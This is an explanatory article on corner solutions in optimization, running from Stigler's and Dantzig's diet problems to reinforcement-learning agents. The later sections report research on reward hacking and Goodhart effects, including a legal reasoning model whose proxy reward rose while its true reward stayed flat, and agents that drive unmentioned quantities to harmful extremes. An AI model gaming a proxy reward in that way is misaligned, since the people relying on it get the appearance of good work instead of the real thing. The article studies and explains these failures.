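# Corner solutions in optimization and the avoidance of side effects

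## The diet problem and the terms of optimization

The diet problem is to find the cheapest combination of foods that supplies every nutrient a person needs. It is a standard first example in mathematical optimization, the study of how to find the best choice that a set of rules allows. In such problems the best choice often lies at the limit of what the rules allow, which mathematicians call a corner solution. Reaching it can use up things that people care about but left out of the problem. Engineers have worked on this for decades, mostly by adding rules, margins and penalties. Researchers who train artificial agents face a version of the same difficulty, which they call side effects.

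### The cheapest diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would keep an adult healthy for a year. He took nine requirements from a National Research Council report (calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins) and the retail prices of 77 foods from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Stigler knew of no direct way to solve the problem, so he worked by elimination. He removed a food from the list when a mixture of others provided more of every nutrient at the same cost. This left nine foods. By experimenting with those nine, he found a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans that cost $39.93 a year in 1939 prices.

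Two years later, George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised a direct method. His simplex method is a step-by-step procedure for problems in which everything is linear, meaning that twice as much of a food costs twice as much and supplies twice the nutrients. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes the method's first large test. Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards took Stigler's data, now written as 9 equations in 77 unknowns, and divided the columns among nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators. After about 120 man-days, the clerks found the optimum, $39.69, which was 24 cents less than Stigler's figure.

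Stigler warned that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", as quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Dieticians of the time also published low-cost diets, which cost two or three times as much as his. Stigler thought this was because the dieticians allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. If he was right, people were paying about $40 to $80 a year for qualities his calculation left out.

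### Objective, constraints and corners

The diet problem has the same parts as any other optimization problem. The *variables* are the numbers someone gets to choose, here the amount of each of the 77 foods. The *objective* is the function that the optimizer makes as large or as small as it can, here the total cost. A *constraint* is a condition that any acceptable choice has to satisfy. Write xⱼ for the amount of food j, pⱼ for its price, dᵢⱼ for the amount of nutrient i in one unit of it, and rᵢ for the daily minimum of nutrient i. The problem is then:

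minimize Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ dᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ rᵢ for each nutrient i, and xⱼ ≥ 0 for each food j.

Without the last condition, a solver could lower the total cost by including a negative quantity of steak. The *feasible set* contains all the choices that satisfy every constraint. Every diet in it counts as adequate, and the solver chooses among them using only the objective.

Software now solves Stigler's problem in milliseconds. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a tutorial for the company's optimization library, gives a diet of five foods that costs $39.66, three cents less than the clerks' figure. The foods are wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, and the beans account for more than half the cost. The diet provides nutrients in the following amounts:

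| Nutrient | Daily minimum | Supplied by the cheapest diet |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Protein | 70 g | 147 g |
| Calcium | 0.8 g | 0.8 g |
| Iron | 12 mg | 60 mg |
| Vitamin A | 5,000 IU | 5,000 IU |
| Thiamine (B1) | 1.8 mg | 4.1 mg |
| Riboflavin (B2) | 2.7 mg | 2.7 mg |
| Niacin | 18 mg | 27 mg |
| Vitamin C | 75 mg | 75 mg |

The optimal diet meets five of the nine minimums exactly. Nocedal and Wright, in the textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, call an inequality constraint *active* at a point if it holds there with equality, and *inactive* if there is room to spare. An active constraint at the optimum stops the objective from improving further. Raising the calcium minimum, which is active, would make the diet more expensive. The protein minimum is inactive, so it could rise from 70 to 100 grams without changing the diet or its price.

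The diet leaves out 72 foods. The amount of each is zero, the lowest value allowed, so 72 of the "no negative amounts" constraints are also active. An optimum at which one or more variables are at a limit is a *corner solution*. In a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, if an optimum exists, one can ordinarily be found at a vertex, a sharp corner of the feasible set. The cheapest diet is at a vertex, with 5 active minimums and 72 zeros making 77 active constraints, as many as there are variables.

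An *interior solution*, by contrast, is an optimum at which no constraint is active. When someone salts a soup to taste, the best amount is more than none and much less than the whole packet, because too little salt leaves the soup bland and too much makes it inedible. Doubling the size of the packet would not change that amount. Stigler's problem has no interior solution because each extra dollar spent on a food such as beans buys the same nutrients as the last, and the cost rises in proportion to the quantity bought.

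### Dantzig's own diet

Before 1947, military planners hardly used objectives. Dantzig recalled in *Linear Programming* (2002) that they worked from many ad hoc ground rules, which the people in charge issued to narrow down an astronomical number of possible plans. Nobody defined the best plan because nobody could compute it. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to replace the ground rules with an explicit objective. This was a large gain, but it carried a risk, because a rule of thumb may protect something that its author never thought of as a goal, and discarding the rule removes that protection.

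Dantzig found this out when he used a linear program to choose his own meals. In the early 1950s he moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, and a doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig thought the trouble with diets was that one is always hungry, so instead of minimizing cost, the program would maximize the feeling of fullness while keeping intake under 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness as the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. The program ran on RAND's IBM 701 computer with data on more than 500 foods, and Dantzig asked his wife, Anne, to cook whatever it chose.

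The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig looked for a mistake and found that his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so the program counted every gallon entirely towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again.

The second menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt. The doctor replied that they didn't need one, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day. By his account, this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. He published a paper on upper bounds in 1955.

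The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that her husband would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered a couple of cupfuls of finely milled bran instead, so he set an upper bound on bran too. The following menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Anne had been reading the menus and thought some of the ideas in them were good. Instead of a fifth run, she put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

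Dantzig enjoyed telling this anecdote and told it some forty years after the event, so the exact quantities are not very reliable. But the pattern is what one would expect from any linear program. He did not record which constraint limited the vinegar to 500 gallons. It was most likely the calorie limit, which would mean that his table listed vinegar at no more than three calories a gallon. If the table had listed no calories for vinegar, and no other constraint had limited it, the program would have had no finite answer.

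### Two different faults

The vinegar and the bouillon look like the same joke told twice, but the program had gone wrong in different ways.

The program chose vinegar because of an error in the data. The objective already accounted for water content, but someone had entered the wrong figure for vinegar, one of 500 foods. With the right figure, vinegar would have had little dry weight and no special rule would have been necessary. Unfortunately, an optimizer is good at finding such errors. A person planning meals from the same table might never have looked at the vinegar row, but the program compared every row and chose the one whose error most improved its score.

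The bouillon result may not have involved any wrong numbers, since two hundred cubes do contain a great deal of dry matter. The problem did not mention salt, and checking the table against better tables would not have added it. Salt here is an *unmentioned quantity*, something people care about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. The doctor's answer explains why it was missing. The requirements worked well for human readers, who supply the limit on salt themselves without noticing. Conversable Economist makes much the same point, that a computer solves the problem as stated, and that the issues most likely to go unstated are the ones that seemed too obvious to mention.

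A third gap, between what Dantzig measured and what he wanted, underlies both faults, and perfect data on dry weight would not have closed it. Dry weight was his *proxy objective*, the function given to the optimizer. His *true objective*, the thing the designer wants, was closer to a diet he could live on without feeling hungry.

The molasses shows a weakness in Dantzig's repairs, which limited particular foods. A limit on bran did nothing about whatever made bran optimal, so the optimum moved to the nearest substitute. A limit on salt itself would have covered bouillon and every other salty food in the table, including those he had not thought of. But to set that limit he would have had to know that salt was the problem, which he learned by drinking the bouillon.

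Nutritional economists have since taken the second approach. *Are healthy foods affordable?* (Masters, Wallingford and colleagues, 2025) sets out the modern version of Stigler's problem, in which energy intake must equal a person's requirement and each nutrient has an upper bound as well as a lower one. The 60 milligrams of iron in the table above would therefore have to fall below a maximum, which Stigler did not set. From 2016 onwards, studies also began to require variety, which Stigler had deliberately left out, by adding requirements for whole food groups. The standard behind the figures that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Bank now publish each year calls for at least 11 items from six groups, including three vegetables, two fruits and two foods from animals. Masters and colleagues treat the result as a benchmark for whether people could afford to eat well,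 to compare with what they do eat, and it still leaves out cooking time and taste.

### From diets to agents

Dantzig's program produced a single menu, which a person read before anyone followed it. An *agent*, by contrast, acts on its surroundings repeatedly and responds to what it observes. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and its *reward* is the number it is trained to accumulate, which serves as the objective. A *side effect* is a change the agent makes to the world that its task did not call for.

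Suppose an agent did Dantzig's shopping every day, with no one reading the menu first, and earned reward for each pound of dry weight it brought home. It might well buy all the bouillon cubes in the local shops. The reward doesn't include the stock left for other customers, so neighbours who then found none would be suffering a side effect.

### A problem with two quantities

A diet with 77 foods is too large to follow by hand. The same difficulty fits into a problem with two variables.

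A workshop has ten units of some resource, say hours of labour. It spends a of them on output, which the designer measures, and b of them on upkeep, which the designer values but has not asked for. Labour is limited and neither amount can be negative, so the feasible set is

a + b ≤ 10, a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0.

On a graph this is a triangle with its corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The workshop starts at a = 2 and b = 5, which leaves three of its ten hours idle.

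The proxy objective is a. The true objective is √a + √b, which at the start is √2 + √5, or about 3.65.

Upkeep is an unmentioned quantity in the sense that no constraint specifies how much of it the designer wants. Salt was missing from Dantzig's problem in the same sense. The constraints that contain b only set physical limits: the day has ten hours, and upkeep cannot be negative.

The square roots express diminishing returns. The first hour of upkeep adds 1 to the true objective, and it takes three more hours to add another 1. Each hour taken away from upkeep therefore lowers the true objective by more than the one before. At the start, an extra hour adds more through output (about 0.35 per hour) than through upkeep (about 0.22), so a designer who watched only the first small step would see the proxy and the true objective rise together.

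## Why an optimum lies at a corner, and when it does not

The cheapest diet was at a vertex of the feasible set and contained only 5 of the 77 foods. Both facts follow from the geometry of linear programs, not from the particular food prices of 1939. The same geometry applies to an agent that maximizes expected reward, because it is also solving a linear program, though its variables are less obvious than amounts of food.

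### The vertex theorem

According to the *fundamental theorem of linear programming*, if the feasible set has a vertex and the problem has an optimal solution, then at least one vertex is optimal. Both conditions are mild. A feasible set with flat sides lacks a vertex only if it contains a straight line that extends forever in both directions, which is impossible when amounts cannot be negative. An optimal solution exists unless the constraints cannot all be satisfied or the objective can improve without limit, as it would have with unlimited calorie-free vinegar.

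In two dimensions, the points where a linear objective takes a given value form a straight line, and a better value gives a parallel line further along. As the line moves in the improving direction, the last part of the feasible set it touches is a vertex, or a whole edge with a vertex at each end.

The lecture chapter *LP Formulation and Geometry* proves the general case. A vertex is a feasible point that does not lie between two other feasible points. Suppose an optimal point does lie between two others. Because the objective is linear, its value at the optimal point is a weighted average of its values at the other two. Neither of those values can be better than the optimum, so both must equal it. The objective is therefore constant along the line through all three points, and one can move along that line without loss until another constraint becomes active. Each move adds an active constraint,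 so a few moves lead to a vertex.

A similar argument limits the number of foods. Suppose a diet contains ten foods and the problem has nine nutrient minimums. Because there are ten amounts to vary and only nine totals to hold fixed, the shopper can always trade some foods for others without changing any nutrient total. If the trade raises the cost, the shopper can reverse it. Since every food has a positive price, a trade that does not raise the cost must reduce the amount of some food, and the shopper can continue until a food is gone. This leaves at most nine foods, at no greater cost. A minimum that the diet exceeds does not need to be held fixed, which is why the cheapest diet, with five active minimums, has five foods. A planner who wants more variety has to add constraints, as the modern standard of 11 items does, or give up the linear objective.

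The theorem also reduces an infinite search to a finite one, but the finite search can still be very large. By the counting rule in *LP Formulation and Geometry*, a problem with 77 foods and nine minimums could have up to 460 billion vertices. Dantzig's simplex method avoids listing them all by moving from one vertex to a neighbouring one with a better value until no neighbour is better.

### How a small change in the objective moves the optimum

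Consider the problem of maximizing x + cy, where c is a fixed number, subject to

x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The feasible set has four vertices: (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). When c is positive, only the last two can be optimal.

| c | Value at (3, 1) | Value at (0, 4) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | (3, 1) |
| 0.99 | 3.99 | 3.96 | (3, 1) |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | the whole edge between them |
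| 1.01 | 4.01 | 4.04 | (0, 4) |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | (0, 4) |

As c rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the optimum jumps from (3, 1) to (0, 4). The optimal value hardly changes, and staying at (3, 1) when c = 1.01 would lose only 0.03, less than one per cent. A small error in a price can therefore change the whole plan, even though the two plans are almost equally good.

### Convex objectives and bang-bang control

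Corners remain optimal when the objective curves upwards, as it does with increasing returns, where each unit is worth more than the last. Such a function is *convex*, which means its value at a mixture of two points is never more than the same mixture of its values at those points. A mixture therefore never has a higher value than the better of the two points.

In 1958 Heinz Bauer proved a general version, now known as *Bauer's maximum principle*, which states that a continuous convex function on a compact convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point. In ordinary space, *compact* means closed and bounded, and an extreme point is one that does not lie between two others in the set. Ball (2023), in *Bauer’s Maximum Principle for Quasiconvex Functions*, proves the result under a weaker condition than convexity, that the function's value at a mixture of two points never exceeds the larger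 of its values at those points. The feasible set need not have sharp corners. Every point on the rim of a disc is an extreme point, so on a disc the principle shows only that an optimum lies somewhere on the rim.

A method that maximizes a convex objective in small steps can settle at the wrong corner, a difficulty that linear objectives don't have. On the four-cornered set above, x² + y² equals 10 at (3, 1) and 16 at (0, 4), but every small step from (3, 1) within the set lowers it, so the method can stop there.

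Something similar happens when the choice is a sequence of actions over time. Suppose a driver has to cover 100 metres as quickly as possible, starting and ending at rest, in a car that can accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. The fastest plan is five seconds of full acceleration followed by five seconds of full braking. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*, because the control is always at one limit or the other.

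The explanation comes from the maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s. At each instant, the optimal control maximizes a quantity called the Hamiltonian, which combines the immediate payoff with the value of the change in the system's state. If the payoff and the change in state are both linear in the control u, the Hamiltonian has the form h(t) + s(t)u, where s(t) does not depend on the current choice of u. A linear function on the interval from −4 to 4 is largest at one of the ends, so u is 4 when s(t) is positive and −4 when it is negative. If s(t) stays at zero for a period, all values of u tie, as they do at c = 1, and intermediate values can be optimal.

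If the driver has 20 seconds and wants to minimize the total of squared acceleration instead, acceleration falls steadily from 1.5 to −1.5, passing zero halfway through. The car's limit of 4 no longer affects the plan.

### Optima away from the corners

Squaring the acceleration made gentle driving optimal because each extra unit of acceleration then added a larger penalty than the one before. For a maximum, the corresponding property is *strict concavity*, which means that the value at a mixture of two different points is always greater than the same mixture of their values. This favors mixtures, so the optimum can lie in the interior.

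On the same four-cornered set, the function −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² is largest at (1, 1), where it equals zero and no constraint is active. Raising the limit on x + y from 4 to 400 would not change this maximum.

A strictly concave objective has an interior optimum only if its peak lies inside the feasible set. If the peak moves to (5, 5), outside the set, the best feasible point is (2, 2), the closest one to the peak. This point is in the middle of the edge x + y = 4, so one constraint is active but the point is not a vertex.

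### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions and multipliers

One set of conditions covers all these cases. Suppose the problem is to maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for each constraint i. The *gradient* ∇f is the vector that points in the direction in which f rises fastest. At an optimum x*, there are ordinarily numbers λᵢ, the *multipliers*, that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
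|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | ∇f(x*) = Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x*) | The gradient of the objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the constraints. |
| Primal feasibility | gᵢ(x*) ≤ bᵢ | The point satisfies every constraint. |
| Dual feasibility | λᵢ ≥ 0 | No multiplier is negative. |
| Complementary slackness | λᵢ(bᵢ − gᵢ(x*)) = 0 | A constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. |

Together, these conditions mean that any small step that would improve the objective would also break an active constraint. Rockafellar (2007), in *Fundamentals of Optimization*, traces the idea to Lagrange, who considered only equality constraints in the eighteenth century. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker extended it to inequalities around 1950. William Karush had reached the same conditions in a 1939 master's thesis, but few people noticed it at the time.

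A multiplier is also a price. It measures how much the optimum would improve if the constraint were one unit looser, which is why economists call it a *shadow price*. For curved problems this is exact only for very small changes. In the example with c = 0.9, the optimum is (3, 1), and the active constraints are x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3, whose gradients are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Stationarity requires

(1, 0.9) = λ₁(1, 1) + λ₂(1, 0),

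so λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.1. As a check, raising the first limit to 5 moves the optimum to (3, 2) and its value from 3.9 to 4.8, a gain of 0.9. Raising the second limit to 4 instead moves the optimum to (4, 0), a gain of 0.1.

If c is 1.1 instead, the equation gives λ₂ = −0.1 at the same corner, which violates dual feasibility. The negative multiplier means that the objective would improve if x moved below its limit of 3, so (3, 1) is no longer optimal. The new optimum is (0, 4), where x is below that limit and the multiplier is zero.

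At an interior optimum every multiplier is zero, so the gradient of the objective must be zero. A linear objective has the same gradient everywhere, so it can have an interior optimum only if that gradient is zero, in which case every point is equally good.

The conditions can hold at a point that is not a global maximum. For the convex objective x² + y², they hold at (3, 1) with multipliers of 2 and 4, although (0, 4) is better. They guarantee a global maximum when the objective is concave and the feasible set is convex. They can also fail at a true optimum. *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions* (Iancu, 2025) gives the example of minimizing x subject to x³ ≥ 0. The minimum is at x = 0, but the gradient of x³ is zero there, so no multiplier can balance the equation. This failure cannot happen when all the constraints are linear.

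### Policies as points in a feasible set

The standard model of an agent is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The agent's expected total reward is a complicated function of its policy, because changing the action in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others, but a change of variables makes the function linear.

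The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

If R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the expected total reward is

J = Σ η(s, a)R(s, a).

The rewards correspond to food prices and the occupancies to the amounts bought. The constraints are also linear. No occupancy can be negative, and the discounted visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals.

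That gives one equation per state. By the same reasoning as for the diet, a vertex has no more nonzero occupancies than there are states. Each state the agent visits has at least one action with nonzero occupancy, so at a vertex it has exactly one. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state is *deterministic*, and the deterministic policies are the vertices. With 10 states and two actions, there can be 1,024 of them. As with the jump at c = 1, a slight change in the reward can make a very different deterministic policy optimal.

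### What an entropy bonus changes

Designers often prevent such jumps by rewarding randomness. The *entropy* of a policy in a given state is −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is zero for a deterministic choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. An *entropy bonus* adds this quantity, weighted by α, to the reward.

The bonus keeps policies off the vertices because of its slope at zero. As the probability of an action approaches zero, the entropy gained by raising it slightly grows without limit, while the reward lost stays in proportion to the change. Some probability on every action is therefore always worth having. For a single decision with rewards r(a), the KKT conditions give

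π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ exp(r(a′)/α),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′. Iancu derives the same exponential form for entropy problems in general, and an exponential is never zero.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9. Without a bonus, the best policy takes the first every time. With α = 0.1 it takes the first 73 per cent of the time, and with α = 1 only 52 per cent. At either value of α, the probabilities would shift smoothly if the two rewards gradually changed places. But the bonus does not depend on what the actions do, so it keeps some probability on harmful actions as well as harmless ones. A larger α brings the policy closer to choosing at random, and random choice may or may not be safe.

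### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used this geometry to study what happens to a true reward when an agent trains on a proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They looked for one form of it, in which the true reward first rises as the agent optimizes the proxy and then falls.

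They built small artificial environments of four kinds: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions. The largest had 512 states. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random and took one as the true reward. They blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies, from very close to the true reward to nearly unrelated. They then computed policies for each proxy at 27 levels of optimization pressure, which they varied either by reducing the weight of an entropy bonus or by using a rule that picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. The policy was close to random at the lowest pressure and close to the best vertex for the proxy at the highest.

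The experiment produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3 per cent of them, the true reward was lower at full pressure on the proxy than at some earlier level of pressure.

The 19.3 per cent figure counts every drop, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones. It also depends on how the researchers mixed their proxies. In a separate set of 1,000 environments, drops grew with the distance between proxy and true reward, so a sample with more distant proxies would probably have given a higher figure. Also, nobody designed these rewards for a purpose. The study is good evidence that drops can happen without an unusual environment or a perverse proxy, but it does not estimate how often they happen in deployed systems.

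### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues attribute the fall to the boundaries of the feasible set, and the four-cornered set from earlier illustrates this. Suppose the proxy is x + 0.5y and the true objective is x + 2y. The path starts at (1, 1) and follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest within the set.

| Point on the path | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|
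| (1, 1), the start | 1.5 | 3 |
| (2.33, 1.67), where the path meets x + y = 4 | 3.17 | 5.67 |
| (3, 1), the best point for the proxy | 3.5 | 5 |

In the interior, the path can follow the proxy's direction. The angle between the proxy and the true objective is about 37 degrees, and because this is less than 90 degrees, both rise together. When the path reaches x + y = 4, it has to turn, and it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the edge towards (3, 1). This lowers the true objective, which has its maximum of 8 at the other end of the edge.

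The true reward can start to fall at a turn only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward (37 degrees here) is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the wall (18 degrees here). This is why proxies close to the true reward caused fewer drops. In a set with many walls, the path turns many times, and each turn takes it further from the proxy's own direction, so the risk increases as optimization goes on. The best policy for a slightly different proxy may be at another vertex, in which case the policy, in the paper's words, "snaps to a different endpoint".

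### Stopping before the turn

If the harm begins at a wall, one remedy is to stop there. The researchers' rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as the next step would satisfy

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖,

where the distance is between occupancy measures and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, counting only the directions in which occupancies can vary. The reasoning is geometric. A true reward within θ of the proxy can fall along a step only if the step is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, and on such a step the proxy rises at less than sin θ times its maximum rate. Among the policies along the path, this stopping point has the best worst case, provided that the proxy's rate of gain never increases along the way.

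In the example, the proxy rises along the edge at 0.32 times its maximum rate. This is below the sine of 37 degrees, 0.6, so a designer with the right bound would stop at (2.33, 1.67) and keep the true value of 5.67. A designer who wrongly believed the angle to be at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.17 and continue to (3, 1). Stopping early can also lose value. If the true objective were x alone, which is 27 degrees from the proxy, stopping early would give 2.33 when 3 was available.

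In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop when it used the actual angle, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In the random environments the typical loss was close to zero, but a minority of bad cases raised the average to 10 per cent. In the cliff environments a typical run lost over 40 per cent. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding the drop is essential. The rule also requires the occupancy measure and a trustworthy bound on the angle, both of which are hard to obtain for a large system.

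### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a later method for dealing with the first of those difficulties. The method trains a classifier to estimate the ratio between the current policy's occupancies and those of a reference policy, then uses the estimate to construct a worst-case reward on which the policy trains. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so a policy with the best worst-case reward need not be at a vertex, even without an entropy bonus.

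Optimizing a proxy can also fail when no boundary deflects the search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes this to how often the proxy makes very large errors. Suppose someone keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores. If large errors are rare compared with large differences in true value, most of those options are good. As large errors become more common, more of the high scores are due to error, and further selection stops helping. In the worst case, stricter selection lowers the expected true value.

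*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses information theory to reach a conclusion close to the early-stopping result. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. But for any positive number of bits, some proxy allows a sufficiently limited agent to improve on present performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It is an existence result, so it supports limiting optimization but does not identify the right limit for a particular system.

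Language models can also be trained without the true reward rising and then falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The 2023 measure would record little in such a run because it counts only falls from an earlier peak, and the true reward never rose far enough to have one.

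## When a quantity left out of the objective is driven to its limit

Karwowski and colleagues drew their proxy and true rewards at random, but a designer's proxy usually differs from the true objective because it includes only some of the things the designer cares about, as Dantzig's program left out salt. An optimizer often pushes the omitted quantities to their limits. Whether it does so, and how much harm follows, depends on a few conditions that a small problem illustrates.

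### Russell's remark

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing n variables for an objective that depends on only k of them "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable. He was replying on Edge.org to *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in which Jaron Lanier had argued that the danger lies in machines that can do physical harm, and hardly at all in the algorithms that run them.

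"Unconstrained" cannot mean that the variables have no limits, because then they would have no extreme values to reach. It means that nobody wrote a constraint to protect them. Russell also hedged the remark twice, with "often" and "may". Writing it out as an argument makes clear what the hedges cover:

1. The objective ignores some quantity that people care about.
2. Improving the objective uses that quantity up.
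3. The optimizer is strong enough to use it up completely.
4. The quantity's limit lies where the harm is serious.

If the first three premises hold, the quantity ends at its limit. Only with the fourth does it follow that anyone should mind.

### The workshop with nothing to protect upkeep

The workshop starts with 2 of its 10 hours on output (a), 5 on upkeep (b) and 3 idle. Its proxy is a, and its true objective is √a + √b. Upkeep does not affect the proxy, so an optimizer that follows the proxy's steepest ascent first increases a using only idle time and leaves b unchanged. When a reaches 5, the constraint a + b ≤ 10 becomes active, and every further hour of output must come from upkeep. The proxy reaches its maximum at the vertex (10, 0).

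| Output a | Upkeep b | Idle hours | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.65 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 9.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The workshop's true optimum is (5, 5). Optimizing the proxy moves the workshop straight to that point and then past it, ending at 3.16, which is worse than where it started.

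For most of the path, though, the true objective is higher than at the start. Even with nine hours on output and one on upkeep, it is 4.00. It falls below its starting value only when upkeep drops under 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes a day, and losing those last 17 minutes lowers it by 0.49. So much of the loss comes at the end because the slope of the square root grows without limit as upkeep approaches zero. A designer who checked at a = 9 and extrapolated from the losses so far would expect a much smaller final loss.

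### Changing one premise at a time

Including upkeep in the objective would not necessarily protect it. If the proxy were a + 0.9b, moving an hour from upkeep to output would still gain 0.1, so the optimum would still be (10, 0). If the weight on upkeep were 1.1, the optimum would jump to (0, 10), and the workshop would maintain its machines all day and make nothing. With a linear objective, then, undervaluing a quantity can have the same effect as leaving it out.

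Suppose the people in the workshop also care about the volume of the radio, which goes from 0 to 10 and takes no labour. The volume doesn't affect the proxy, so its final setting depends on the algorithm. A method that follows the gradient leaves the dial where it was. The simplex method returns a vertex, so it leaves the radio either silent or at full volume, even though neither improves the proxy. An interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible set, would end near 5. An uncoupled quantity can therefore reach an extreme by accident, but limiting it doesn't reduce the proxy, since any limit on the volume leaves output at ten hours.

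A quantity left out of the objective can still be useful for achieving it. If every hour of output required two hours of upkeep, the plan that maximizes the proxy would be 3.33 hours of output and 6.67 of upkeep. Upkeep would rise from its starting value of 5, although no one asked for it, and the true objective would rise to 4.41. If every hour of output required only half an hour of upkeep, the plan would be 6.67 hours of output and 3.33 of upkeep. Upkeep would fall but stay well above zero. An optimizer keeps only as much of a complementary quantity as the objective requires, which may or may not be as much as people want.

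The cheapest diet supplies far more protein than the minimum because cheap foods happened to be rich in it. If Stigler had forgotten the protein requirement, the solver would have returned the same diet. The diet supplies exactly the minimum of vitamin C, and only the constraint kept the amount that high, so it would have fallen if he had forgotten that requirement. An omission changes the optimum only if the missing constraint would have been active. Whether it would have been is hard to know in advance, because finding out requires writing the constraint down.

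An optimizer that stopped anywhere short of 9.7 hours would leave the workshop better off than at the start. A weak optimizer can therefore help even when a stronger one with the same proxy does harm.

If fire regulations required four hours of upkeep a day for unrelated reasons, the proxy's optimum would be (6, 4), with a true value of 4.45. Upkeep would be at its lower limit, as Russell described, and the loss would be half a per cent. If instead there were no regulations and the true objective were log a + log b, the workshop would still choose (10, 0), but the true value would fall without limit as it approached that point. The two proxy problems differ only in the lower limit on upkeep, and neither contains information about how bad its solution is.

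### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built versions of these premises into a general model and asked when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each measured so that more of it strictly increases the person's utility U, the true objective. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy objective can refer to just J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The proxy also strictly increases in each attribute it includes.

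A state s of the world is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. One can think of C as measuring how much of a shared resource the state uses. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot starts from some initial state and changes the world continuously, staying feasible, until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no maximum, the robot raises it without limit. The robot's path is otherwise arbitrary.

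The assumption that C increases in every attribute matters a lot. It makes all the attributes compete, because more of one leaves less room for the others. This rules out the radio, which used no labour, and the workshop in which output depended on upkeep.

*Theorem 1* states that if the robot's path converges to some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the workshop's robot settled at (9, 1). Moving 0.1 hours from upkeep to output is feasible and raises the proxy from 9 to 9.1, so a complete optimization cannot end at (9, 1). The same exchange is possible at any state where an unmentioned attribute is above its bound, because lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the resource for a mentioned one.

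This argument does not require a linear objective or a feasible set with flat sides, so it covers cases that the vertex theorem does not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". The workshop under fire regulations is close to an example of this, since upkeep ends at its bound and almost nothing is lost.

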